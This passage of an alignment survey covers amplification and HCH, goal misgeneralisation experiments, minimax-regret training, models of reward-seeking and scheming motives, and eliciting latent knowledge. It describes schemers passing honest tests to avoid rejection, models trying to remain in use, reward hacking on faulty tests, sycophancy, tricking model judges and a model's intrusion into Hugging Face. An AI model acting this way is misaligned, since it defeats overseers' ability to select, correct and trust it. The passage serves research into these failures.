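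A language model could fail in a similar way. If it cannot follow an expert's reasoning, it may instead copy her tone and occasional mistakes.

Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes that the person should act in ways the model can copy. A second model, the evaluator, tries to tell their work apart. The person must always complete the task, but within that limit she and the model each try to make their work look like the other's. In the blocks example, she would learn to stack slowly. The model gets no reward for results in the world, so only the person deliberately pursues the task. When developers use the finished system, they occasionally pause it and have her produce her own action without seeing the model's, so that reading the model's action can't change her mind.

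This method works only if the person and the model can do the task in the same way. If the person can only walk and the model can only crawl, for example, the model learns not to move at all. The person would also need to understand what the evaluator is looking for, perhaps with the help of other models.

Exact imitation may be too difficult. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of Christiano's approach, observed that it is harder to build a Go program that plays exactly like a particular master than one that beats him. He agreed that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but asked how quickly that assurance fades as the copy becomes less exact. A copy that differed only in being slightly less clever would probably be safe, but one that merely seemed human to human inspectors could differ in every way they fail to notice. Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation,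 and hoped instead that a more capable overseer with some insight into the model's reasoning could recognise actions with harmful side effects.

### Would a tree of people be safe and capable?

Hubinger's argument also assumes that HCH would be trying to do what we want. His main reason is that HCH consists only of people, whom developers can choose and instruct. One reader objected that human society also consists only of people, yet often does things no sensible individual would choose.

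Yudkowsky argued that if each person sees only a small question, nobody may understand what the whole tree is doing, and good intentions can influence only what somebody understands. He imagined kind people carrying out the steps of a computer program without knowing its purpose, and said their kindness would not make the program kind. Christiano replied that he was not relying on good parts to guarantee a good whole. He thought harm comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and he hoped to increase the tree's abilities without introducing them.

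It is hard to decide how much each person should see. Some text might corrupt a reader, through a misleading philosophical argument or a threat, and she could then pass it to others in the tree. Showing everyone only short, simple messages makes such an attack harder, but people may then be able to solve hard problems only by following procedures they do not understand. Hubinger thinks people would need to see a good deal, and doubts that the restricted version could do very much.

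There may also be more than one HCH. cousin_it, commenting on paulfchristiano's post, noted that the amplification step probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. If a person passes her question to the model and repeats its reply, then any set of answers is a fixed point, including false ones. Developers can avoid this by requiring each question to be easier than the one before, until people can answer it without the model. Those answers then determine all the others.

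Giving the people in the tree very cautious instructions reduces these dangers, but it also makes the tree less useful. A critic remarked that HCH would be perfectly safe if everyone in it refused to answer anything except simple arithmetic. Hubinger agreed, and restated his view that with carefully instructed people, HCH is more likely to be too weak than to be unsafe. A year later, he called HCH "likely insufficiently capable" in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, posted as evhub (2021).

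In the discussion of that post, Yudkowsky argued that designing a machine with carefully chosen effects over hours or days requires reasoning about distant consequences somewhere in the system. The researcher John Wentworth suggested that Hubinger had merely moved this reasoning into HCH, which must then be either dangerous or, more realistically, too weak. Hubinger answered that a myopic imitator can do any amount of reasoning about the distant future, as long as it does so only to work out what HCH would say. If HCH would deceive people, a faithful copy would too, so developers must choose something to copy that would not. Myopia can therefore keep a model from adding aims of its own, but it does not make what the model copies any safer.

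More recently, Steven Byrnes questioned whether copying can capture a person's ability to learn. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he imagines a language model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given a textbook on the subject in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not build on those ideas, because its parameters stay fixed, whereas a student's brain changes over months of study. Others replied that a model can write explanations for itself and read them back, and that reinforcement learning could train it to do this well. Nobody had run the experiment. Iterated amplification changes the model's parameters between rounds, so even if Byrnes is right, a model could acquire new ideas through further training on the tree's answers. However, the people in the tree would still have to come up with those ideas in the short time each of them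 has.

### The advantage of judging over writing

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Hubinger acknowledges that ratings may therefore teach a model faster than examples do, and that a model that searches for approved answers may find ideas that no person in an HCH tree would have had. When Christiano defined HCH, he guessed that a version that maximises people's evaluations could probably be as capable as the learning algorithm behind it, but that a version that predicts their answers probably could not.

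Hubinger replies that the same search also finds ideas that merely sound good. People soon learn to reject bad ideas that fail as soon as somebody tries them, but the flaws in a bad transit plan might take a decade to show, and maximising approval would look like the better method until then. He also thinks that imitation could compete on work that is mainly thinking and writing, since it would benefit from every general improvement in language models. Developers could concentrate on the most informative questions instead of treating all examples alike.

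The choice therefore depends on whether people helped by a model can tell a good answer from a convincing one. If they can, maximising approval removes errors that imitation would preserve, as it did in the window example once the raters knew the facts. Otherwise, imitation at least doesn't train the model to find the most convincing errors.

However, a model can be guided by people's approval without having a reason to manipulate them. In *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes uses a distinction from Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. An agent that maximises the rating it will eventually receive has reason to deceive or brainwash the person who gives it, but an agent that evaluates its plans by that person's present judgement does not, because she would object to a plan to brainwash her. Byrnes compares this to a man who is proud of being honest because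 somebody he admires values honesty. If he tricked that person into thinking him honest, he would lose the honesty he is proud of.

Byrnes does not believe that iterated amplification could produce such an agent, and he offers no other method of building one. An agent considers far too many plans for a person to inspect, so it would need a learned substitute for her judgement, which might be wrong. The agent would also be limited by what she knows. It would have no sound basis for approving or rejecting a nanotechnology proposal that used concepts she had never met. Imitation has the same limit, but under either approach the model cannot succeed by changing the person's mind.

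### From toy problems to current models

Christiano and colleagues tested imitative amplification in 2018 on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. They replaced the person with a short program that divided each question into easier ones. In one problem, the model was given a rule for rearranging 64 items and had to predict where an item would end up after many applications of the rule. The program divided the question of where an item would be after 16 applications into two steps, first finding where it would be after eight and then where an item in that position would be after eight more. A second neural network learned to imitate the program, which reduced how often the researchers had to run it.

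The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. Its training took 6,000 to 24,000 consultations with the program, whereas direct training took tens of millions of correct examples. This supports the idea that teaching a model to divide problems can take far fewer examples than showing it the solutions.

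Errors also built up in the experiments, because the model was always somewhat less accurate than the combined system it was copying and harder questions required several correct sub-answers. If a question needs three sub-answers and the model gets each right 95% of the time, it gets all three right only 86% of the time. HCH doesn't have this problem because it is defined as having perfect copying at every level.

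Christiano and colleagues say that their results do not show whether people can divide up interesting real tasks. OpenAI adds in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) that no human had yet provided the training signal, though the company planned to try it. The researchers also suspected that many important applications would use the combined system to learn a reward function, which the model would then maximise. By 2020 Christiano and Ought, an organisation that studied how people can divide up reasoning tasks, had moved from imitation towards approval. One reason Saunders gave was that experiments with real people were easier to run with approval.

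Later methods borrow parts of amplification. *EnsemW2S* (2024) trains several weak models on human-level data, combines their predictions token by token, and uses the combined predictions to train a stronger model. The stronger model improves on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problem. As in amplification, the combined teacher is better than its members, but no person divides up the questions and the student does not contribute to the teacher's answers.

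DeepSeek uses the model being trained as its own judge, which is closer to the approval-based scheme. In that scheme, a person consults the model before deciding, but DeepSeek replaces the person with a rubric and some human annotation. Perfect training of this kind would not lead to a tree of people, so Hubinger's argument for the safety of HCH does not apply.

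## Why does training pick one model among the many that score equally well?

A training signal applies only to outputs. The four models described earlier all gave the user the same answer, that old glass does not flow, but for different reasons. If they give this answer with the same probability, they have the same cross-entropy, average reward and KL divergence from the base policy. More training on that question cannot distinguish them.

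Something else must decide which of them training produces. The formula for the ideal policy shows how this works on a small scale. When raters scored tactful and blunt corrections equally, the two kept the seven-to-two ratio they had in the base policy. A rough counterpart for whole models is Bayes' rule:

odds of A over B after training = odds of A over B before training × (fit of A / fit of B)

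If models A and B fit the training data equally well, the data don't change the odds between them. The starting odds represent the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others. The network's architecture and the optimiser contribute to this bias, and in a language model so does everything learned in pretraining. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds chance effects, such as the random initial values of the network's parameters.

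*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both have the same best policies in every training situation. Depending on the learner, training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in other situations.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning came from simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The agents trained on 100,000 levels, too many to memorise, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles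 but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The reward was correct throughout, but going right earned as much as going to the coin. The agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so they had learned a little about it. Agents went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of their training levels had randomly placed coins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation.

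The agents might have been heading for the wall rather than just going right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues let them pass through the wall, and they kept going right all 114 times they reached it. The training method used two connected networks, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and a coin's presence did not significantly change them. A single training run had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin, moving right in the actor and reaching the wall in the critic.

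Training can also select a proxy that matches the reward only loosely. In another game, the agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting whenever possible. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or provide more frequent feedback, as keys did here.

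Shah and colleagues found a case that nobody had designed to go wrong. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. In training, it learned to follow an expert partner that knew the order. The researchers then substituted a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent could observe its penalties, so it could have stopped following and searched for the right order itself. Instead, it followed the partner skilfully around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties. Acting at random would usually have earned zero or one point, so the agent's skill at following made its score worse.

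It is hard to predict which proxy an agent will prefer. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more in their mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, most of them on one object and then another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on.

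The agents' choices were consistent, although nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score and predicted choices from the difference between scores, using the same formula that reward models use for people's preferences. In about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting, this correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

The scores also depended on the agent's history. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after training on the second, even when the second goal lacked them. If both goals were red, for example, the agents valued red more and learned less about the second object's shape. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change what an agent preferred. These were small networks in simple mazes, but developers also train language models in stages. What a model learned in an earlier stage could similarly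 determine which of several equally high-scoring models a later stage produces.

### Finding the situations that separate two goals

The CoinRun result suggests that training should include situations where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out how many such situations ordinary training needs and how a different training objective could work with fewer.

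Suppose a mouse must find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner fails in at most 1% of them. If the best possible average return is 1, this mouse averages at least 0.99. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so it may well stop at a policy this good.

Their first theorem generalises this example. Let α be the share of training levels that separate the two goals, δ the share of such levels after training, and C an amount of return that a policy can lose on each of them by pursuing the proxy. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training accepts any policy within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, training can accept a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after training and falls short of the best possible return by more than δC. If 90% of the new mazes have the cheese elsewhere and C is 0.5, a mouse with such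 a policy loses more than 0.45 on average. The theorem shows that this can happen but not how likely it is, because it does not account for the learner's inductive bias.

The alternative objective is minimax regret. A policy's regret on a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. An adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is greatest, and training looks for the policy with the smallest regret against that adversary. For the mouse that runs to the corner, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, which would raise the mouse's average loss from 0.01 to more than 0.5.

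Under this objective, a policy within ε of the optimum is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment. This is because an agent that can see which level it is in could play every level perfectly, so the smallest achievable regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum loses at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the deployment mixture. This second theorem assumes that developers can train on the rare levels and that the reward is correct there.

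Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds, including versions of the cheese and keys games. The share of levels that separated the two goals ranged from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary random sampling, agents in two of the games learned the proxy unless about 10% of the levels separated the goals. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. Methods that repeatedly trained on the levels with the highest estimated regret did better. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, they all produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels separated the goals.

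The best results depended on knowing the highest possible return on each level, which a program calculated by solving the maze. With that information, a method that also created new levels by editing existing ones worked for every nonzero share the researchers tested. Without it, they had to estimate the highest possible return from the highest the agent had achieved. In the test version of the keys game, chests were scarce, so the agent seldom achieved a high return by luck. The estimates of regret were therefore too low, so the adversary chose the wrong levels and the level-editing method did worse than random sampling.

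This limitation is serious for language models. When a question is too hard for people to judge, nobody can calculate the best possible score, and the reward may also be wrong. Even perfect minimax training would only guarantee high returns, which a model could also earn by pursuing reward for its own sake.

### Motives that cause their own selection

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a way to compare such motives. Their behavioural selection model treats an AI model's outputs as the result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that affect what the model does. Some are narrow, such as closing every bracket in a program, and others are broad, such as choosing whatever will earn reward. A pattern gains influence if the outputs it promotes cause training to strengthen it.

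Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. A simplified version of their causal graph is

code → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power

One way to estimate how strongly training favours a motive is to ask what the motive would make the agent do and how much that behaviour would increase the motive's influence in deployment. For example, an agent that wants high reward writes code that earns it, and the optimiser then strengthens whatever computations produced the code.

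Whether training strengthens a motive can depend on how the agent acts on it. Suppose an agent's goal is a large number in the log file that records its reward. Editing the file does not change the reward used in training, so training would not strengthen the motive of an agent that did this. If the agent cannot edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the number in the log and the reward. Training would then strengthen this motive as well.

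Three kinds of motive do as well as possible in this graph. The first is to seek reward or something close to it, such as influence in deployment. Mallen and Shlegeris call agents with this motive fitness-seekers. The second is scheming, in which the agent has a goal beyond deployment, such as long-term power, and earns reward so that training will leave that goal in place. The third is a combination of narrow motives that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour, for example one for passing tests and another for scoring well with the reward model.

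The motive the developers intended does worse whenever the reward is flawed. Suppose 5 of every 100 programming tasks have a faulty test, which only incorrect code can pass. An agent that tries to write correct code passes 95 tests, while a capable agent with any of the three motives passes all 100. If the formula for the ideal policy applied to motives as it does to answers, this difference of 0.05 in average reward would multiply the odds against the intended motive by e^(0.05β). At β = 100 the factor is 148, so an intended motive that began 1,000 times likelier than reward-seeking would still be about seven times likelier. At β = 200 reward-seeking would be 22 times likelier. The calculation is only illustrative, and it overstates the pressure against the intended motive if the model never tries the incorrect code.

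Developers also test a model before releasing it, which adds another round of selection. They can run an "honest test", in which they credibly offer high reward for openly harmful or useless behaviour and accept that the model may take it. The motives would then lead to different behaviour:

| Motive | A faulty test in training | An honest test | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Writes correct code and fails | Declines | Does what the developers want |
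| Reward | Passes | Takes the reward | May act as though a grader were present |
| Influence in deployment | Passes | Declines, to avoid being rejected | Tries to remain in use |
| Scheming for a later goal | Passes | Declines, to avoid being rejected | Seeks power when it can |
| Patchwork | Passes | Depends on its narrow motives | Often behaves much as in training |

Rejecting models that fail the test removes agents that only want reward, but schemers can pass if they recognise what is at stake. An agent may also doubt the developers' offer, particularly if the developers have trained earlier versions to decline it.

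Reward-seeking also has several forms. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes an agent that wants reward for the whole episode (one complete attempt at a task) from an agent that wants a high return on its current action. The return is the sum of later rewards, each discounted by a factor γ for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode and treat it as the return for every action. An agent that cares about the whole episode and one that cares only about its current action then behave alike in training. The second is less dangerous because it has less reason to cooperate with its own later actions, which would make a long plan to seize power harder to carry out.

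Which of these motives training produces depends again on the learner. A general motive such as reward-seeking may be simpler to represent than hundreds of narrow ones, but narrow ones may need less reasoning and so work faster. A schemer also has to reason that earning reward serves its later goal. Redwood Research argues that because this extra step never changes behaviour in training, training may gradually remove it, leaving an agent that just wants reward. The intended motive may also have an advantage, since developers describe it at length in the texts they train the model on.

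### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks it is a mistake to expect agents to want reward merely because training selects for it. He thinks reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce reward optimisers, by which he means agents that reliably choose reward over finishing the task when they can't have both. His reason is that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, and these are usually about the task.

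In his example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever an agent puts trash in a can. This strengthens the computations for recognising trash and picking it up. Later the agent learns what the button does and could press it itself. But no earlier reward has strengthened a tendency to seek the button, and the agent's existing tendencies favour putting trash away. If it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to neglect trash, it has a reason not to press it.

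Turner also argues that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always goes with reward. If the goal in a game is the only red object, training favours agents that go to red objects as strongly as it favours agents that want reward. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their main aim. Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward, but only if the agent tries every action often enough. An agent that never presses a button in training, for example, gets no reward for pressing it.

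This view overlaps with Mallen and Shlegeris's. Their model allows for an agent with many narrow motives, like Turner's trash collector. In both accounts, training strengthens patterns that are already active when reward arrives. They differ mainly on whether those patterns include thoughts about reward. In 2025 Turner acknowledged that he had overlooked how pretraining could supply such thoughts from the start, since language models are trained on a great deal of text about rewards and grading. He now accepts that RLHF may strengthen them and treats the question as empirical. Redwood Research sees signs of reward-seeking in some current models.

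### How quickly could reward-seeking spread?

A mathematical toy model from 2026, *Physics of RL*, explores what happens if thoughts about reward are present but rare. In each training environment, the model reasons about how to get reward with probability p. Its average reward is R when it does so and L when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Overall it gets

average reward = pR + (1 − p)L

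Training changes all three quantities. Suppose R and L lie between 0 and 1 and all three are equally easy to learn. Following the slope of the average reward, the log-odds of p and of L change at these rates:

reward-seeking: p(1 − p)(R − L)

local skill: (1 − p)L(1 − L)

The factor p in the first line makes reward-seeking grow slowly while it is rare, because the model seldom tries it, and faster as it becomes more common. The research group Geodesic examines this effect of the starting point, which it calls "rich-get-richer", in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. The factor R − L means that reward-seeking spreads only while it earns more than the local skill.

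Suppose that p is 1%, R is 0.6 and L is 0.4. Reward-seeking then initially spreads at a rate of about 0.002, while the local skill improves at a rate of about 0.24, roughly 120 times as fast. The local skill may catch up with reward-seeking before reward-seeking spreads much, in which case the model learns to do the task without reasoning about reward.

Now suppose there are many environments, and that a tendency to think about reward carries over fully between them while local skills do not carry over at all. Every environment then speeds up the growth of that tendency, but each local skill improves only through its own environment. With 120 environments, the tendency and a local skill initially grow at the same rate. If p starts at 0.1% instead, this requires 1,200 environments.

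The initial rates do not determine the outcome, because R, L and p change during training. But simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar pattern throughout training. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to become dominant, and the boundary where it becomes dominant is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. This suggests that training on more varied tasks, the usual remedy for narrow proxies such as going right, could make reward-seeking more likely.

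The result depends on the strong assumptions that reasoning about reward earns more reward at first and carries over at least as well as the alternatives. The model also divides all reasoning into two kinds. A reader noted that arithmetic probably also carries over well but isn't reward-seeking, and the author agreed that this is true of most of the abstract reasoning developers want. Varied training could therefore strengthen useful general skills as well, perhaps enough to remove the advantage of thinking about reward. The author suggests testing the model's assumptions on small language models built for the purpose, where researchers can measure how well each kind of reasoning carries over.

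### Counting goals, and changing them

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that an agent might earn high reward as a means to almost any long-term goal, whereas a model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to score as well. In this sense, there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of other kinds, which is one argument for expecting training to produce a schemer.

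Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs, so almost every function that fits the examples gives wrong sums for other pairs, yet networks learn to add new pairs correctly. Training can also reach bad solutions. Other researchers deliberately trained classifiers that were almost perfect on their training data but close to guessing on new data, and found many of them near the good solution that ordinary training had reached.

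This is a sound objection to counting alone, and Carlsmith also acknowledges that the argument needs assumptions about which solutions neural networks tend to learn. But the addition example shows only that networks tend to learn rules that extend to new cases, and those need not be the intended rules. In CoinRun, the unintended rule "go right" also extended to new levels.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI model has a goal beyond its behaviour. They compare the question to asking whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all small black dots are flies, the frog does equally well either way, and they think the question needs no further answer. On their view, it matters that a system behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. Mallen and Shlegeris can accept much of this, since they also use motives only to predict behaviour. The disagreement matters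 when a model meets situations unlike those in training, as a frog would if somebody filled its pond with floating black beads.

A different objection is that selection in training may not settle a model's final aims. Oliver Habryka, who helps curate the forum where Mallen and Shlegeris published their essay, said that it leaves out reflection, which he expects to be among the main influences on the aims of powerful AI systems. A capable model might examine its own aims, find conflicts between them and revise them. Copies of a model could also pass on ideas through shared notes, so an aim could spread because it is persuasive or easy to remember rather than because it earned reward.

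Mallen later agreed that reflection might turn out to be the dominant cause. He compared it to human culture, which explains much of what people want that natural selection does not. If reflection is dominant, even a complete account of which motives training favours would describe only the motives a model starts with. Developers would also need to know which of those motives the model would keep after reflecting on them.

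### How each signal tends to fail

These arguments treat the reward as a single quantity, but developers use several signals that have different flaws. Steven Byrnes, in *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026), claims that each one produces a recognisable kind of bad behaviour:

| Training signal | Typical failure | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Text to imitate | Any human vice found in the text | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which urged a journalist to leave his wife |
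| Human approval | Flattery and agreement | GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for sycophancy |
| An automatic check, such as a set of tests | Satisfying the check by any means, like a genie that grants wishes too literally | An OpenAI model's intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models |
| Approval from another language model | Tricks and false claims of success where the judge is easy to fool | Current models that overstate their work on hard tasks |

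The kinds overlap, and Byrnes expects each to become more common as developers rely more on the training signal that produces it. A language model judge can usually follow the intention behind an instruction, so he does not expect training with one to produce overly literal behaviour. But on difficult tasks the judge may lose track of what happened, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

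The classification describes behaviour rather than underlying motives, and Byrnes bases it largely on other people's reports. One reader objected that imitation does not explain why Bing's chatbot behaved so much worse than others of its time. Byrnes also expects that a model trained only by imitation will try to satisfy automatic checks by any means if the model it imitates learned to do so.

Developers now often combine automatic checks with judgements from language models. Byrnes predicts that the resulting model will try to work out from context which kind of grader it faces, then behave like the literal genie with automatic checks and the trickster with language-model judges. It could do this because it has learned a separate habit for each grader, or because it has a single motive to seek reward. Testing it with an unfamiliar kind of grader could help distinguish these explanations,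 since only a reward-seeking model would be likely to adapt.

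## Does training on answers people endorse make a model say what it knows?

Testing a model with an unfamiliar grader is informative only if somebody can tell whether its answers are right. That is easy for questions about old window panes, where anyone can look up the answer. But a model may know things that nobody training it knows, such as a hidden flaw in a million lines of code it has written. Developers want the model to tell them about such things when they ask, but they can train it only on answers that people were able to give. A model that predicts what a labeller would write fits those answers perfectly without telling anyone more than labellers know.

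### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, sets out this problem with the example of an automated vault that guards a diamond. The vault's AI includes a predictor, which takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program considers many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best.

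Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a robber put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera and carry off the real one. The footage would look perfect. To predict that footage, the predictor must have accounted for the screen, or it would have predicted an empty pedestal. The predictor "knows" about the theft in the sense that something in its computation tracks the theft and makes its predictions more accurate. Extra cameras would help only until the search found a sequence that made the footage from all of them look normal.

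Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. They train it on scenes simple enough that the people labelling them can be sure what happened. Two different kinds of reporter fit all these labels. A translator finds the part of the predictor's computation that tracks the diamond and puts it into words. A human-predictor works out what a person would conclude from the footage and answers with that.

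| What happens | What the camera shows | Translator: is the diamond there? | Human-predictor: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a screen | Diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the third case. If labellers make mistakes, training favours the human-predictor, because it reproduces them. A human-predictor also doesn't stop the search from choosing the sequence with the screen.

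### Why predicting people may be easier to learn

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano's "naive" strategy is to train a model only on questions that people can answer reliably. Many of the machine learning researchers he had spoken to were optimistic about alignment because they expected that some strategy would make capable models report their beliefs honestly. One commenter explained the intuition that answering as well as you can seems a much simpler rule than predicting what a person would say.

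Christiano argues the opposite in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, also from 2021. Both reporters need the same model of the world. If that model already covers people, the human-predictor only has to locate the part that represents what a labeller will write. The translator needs rules that connect the model's internal quantities to words, and natural language contains much arbitrary detail. As an illustration, Christiano supposes that, on top of the world model, the human-predictor takes 1,000 bits to specify and the translator 10,000.

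If the learner's inductive bias halves a model's starting probability for every extra bit of length, the human-predictor starts out 2^9,000 times more likely than the other reporter. Labels that both reporters fit do not change that ratio. Real networks do not follow such a neat rule, but the calculation shows how much a modest difference in length could matter.

Hubinger, who worked on these ideas with Christiano, is less sure that the difference exists. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), he points out that a world model that includes people should already contain a lot about what their words mean, which a translator could reuse. This would not help if the world model represented people as networks of neurons, because it is hard to read word meanings from those. It would also fail if the world model represented how people interpret language together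 with their typical mistakes, because the simplest translator would then copy those mistakes and behave exactly like the human-predictor.

A true answer can also take many forms. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that a model trained to match people's answers has to predict their wording, which requires some understanding of how they think. In response, Christiano dropped the requirement to match and penalised only answers that are unambiguously worse than some alternative.

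### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works however the predictor represents the world. They therefore reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it would produce the human-predictor.

The first proposal is to improve the labels. A person could operate the vault herself, tamper with the camera in ways other people would miss, and then label the scene. A reporter that predicts what an ordinary observer would say would get these scenes wrong. One that predicts what an ideal observer would say, after checking for every trick a person could devise, would get them right but still miss a trick based on physics that no person understands. AI assistants might teach people the physics, but training a predictor to exploit a fact may take far less computation than training an assistant to discover and explain it, so the predictor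 could still use facts that people don't understand.

Other proposals penalise the human-predictor for how it works inside. One is to favour simple reporters. Christiano and colleagues assume that the human-predictor has to contain its own model of how a person reasons, which seems to make it more complex than the translator. In an earlier estimate, Christiano assumed it could use the one inside the predictor. Even on the newer assumption, the penalty can fail, because a model of a person has a fixed size, while the translator grows with the distance between the predictor's concepts and ours. If the predictor tracks only atoms or fields, the translator needs a long chain of definitions to get from those to "diamond".

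Penalising computation time has a similar weakness. The penalty can favour the translator, which looks up what the predictor has already computed, over the human-predictor, which has to reason through each scene as a person would. But if the predictor has 10^13 variables, the translator might need to consult a huge number of them, while imitating a person's reasoning might take no more computation than before. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than the others. They suggested that training on questions that take enough reasoning to answer might make translation the faster option, but left open how to design them.

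They also considered penalising a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late, such as the finished footage. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed where the diamond is. But a robber might disable the camera first and steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. What people will believe is then settled before what happens to the diamond. A reporter could save time by saying that the diamond is safe as soon as the predictor's results show that people will think so.

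A more promising idea is to check answers against each other. If two thefts are nearly identical but the robber's screen has a visible rip in only one, a human-predictor reports only that theft, and people comparing the answers might notice the discrepancy. The counterexample is a reporter that predicts which set of answers people would find consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a consistent false story always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. Finding that story might take more computation than answering honestly, and they say their argument against this remedy is far from conclusive.

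The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related idea. If two situations produce identical footage, the human-predictor must give identical answers, while the translator's answers can differ. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more. However, a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers with irrelevant details.

Christiano's remedy from earlier in 2021 was to train both reporters, the translator and the human-predictor, as two outputs of one model and require them to agree on the training questions. Few descriptions of human behaviour would make people's answers agree with the translator's, so the requirement supplies information about how people use language that the learner no longer has to specify separately. If the world model takes N bits, the two outputs add 11,000 and the requirement saves about 10,000, for a total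 of about N + 1,000, the same as for the human-predictor alone.

This only makes the two equally easy to learn. To favour the translator, Christiano adds questions where a slower, more careful labelling process corrects the ordinary labeller, so a model of the ordinary labeller no longer fits. A model could still predict the careful process, but he hopes this would take more bits. He calls the assumptions behind the calculation "somewhat-heroic".

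Hubinger found that other models can use the requirement to reduce their complexity in the same way. A model that predicts human answers could use it to demand that one part of each training input predict the rest, which would specify most of its world model with little added complexity. Requiring agreement on every possible input, instead of just the training data, makes this much harder. But then the requirement has to exempt questions that people could not understand, and a description of people who understand nothing satisfies it trivially. Meeting the requirement therefore no longer implies much about language, so the translator cannot make up for its extra complexity. Hubinger thought this problem was basically fatal to the version that covers every possible input.

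At the end of 2021 Christiano put the chance that any method solves the problem in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### Weak teachers and strong students

A counterexample shows only that a method could fail. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano urged researchers to test on existing models whether honesty on questions people can check carries over to questions they can't. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the best-known experiment on a closely related question, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a small model instead of a person to supervise a much larger one.

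They first fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, so that it became a mediocre supervisor. It then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and they fine-tuned the large model on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure is

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

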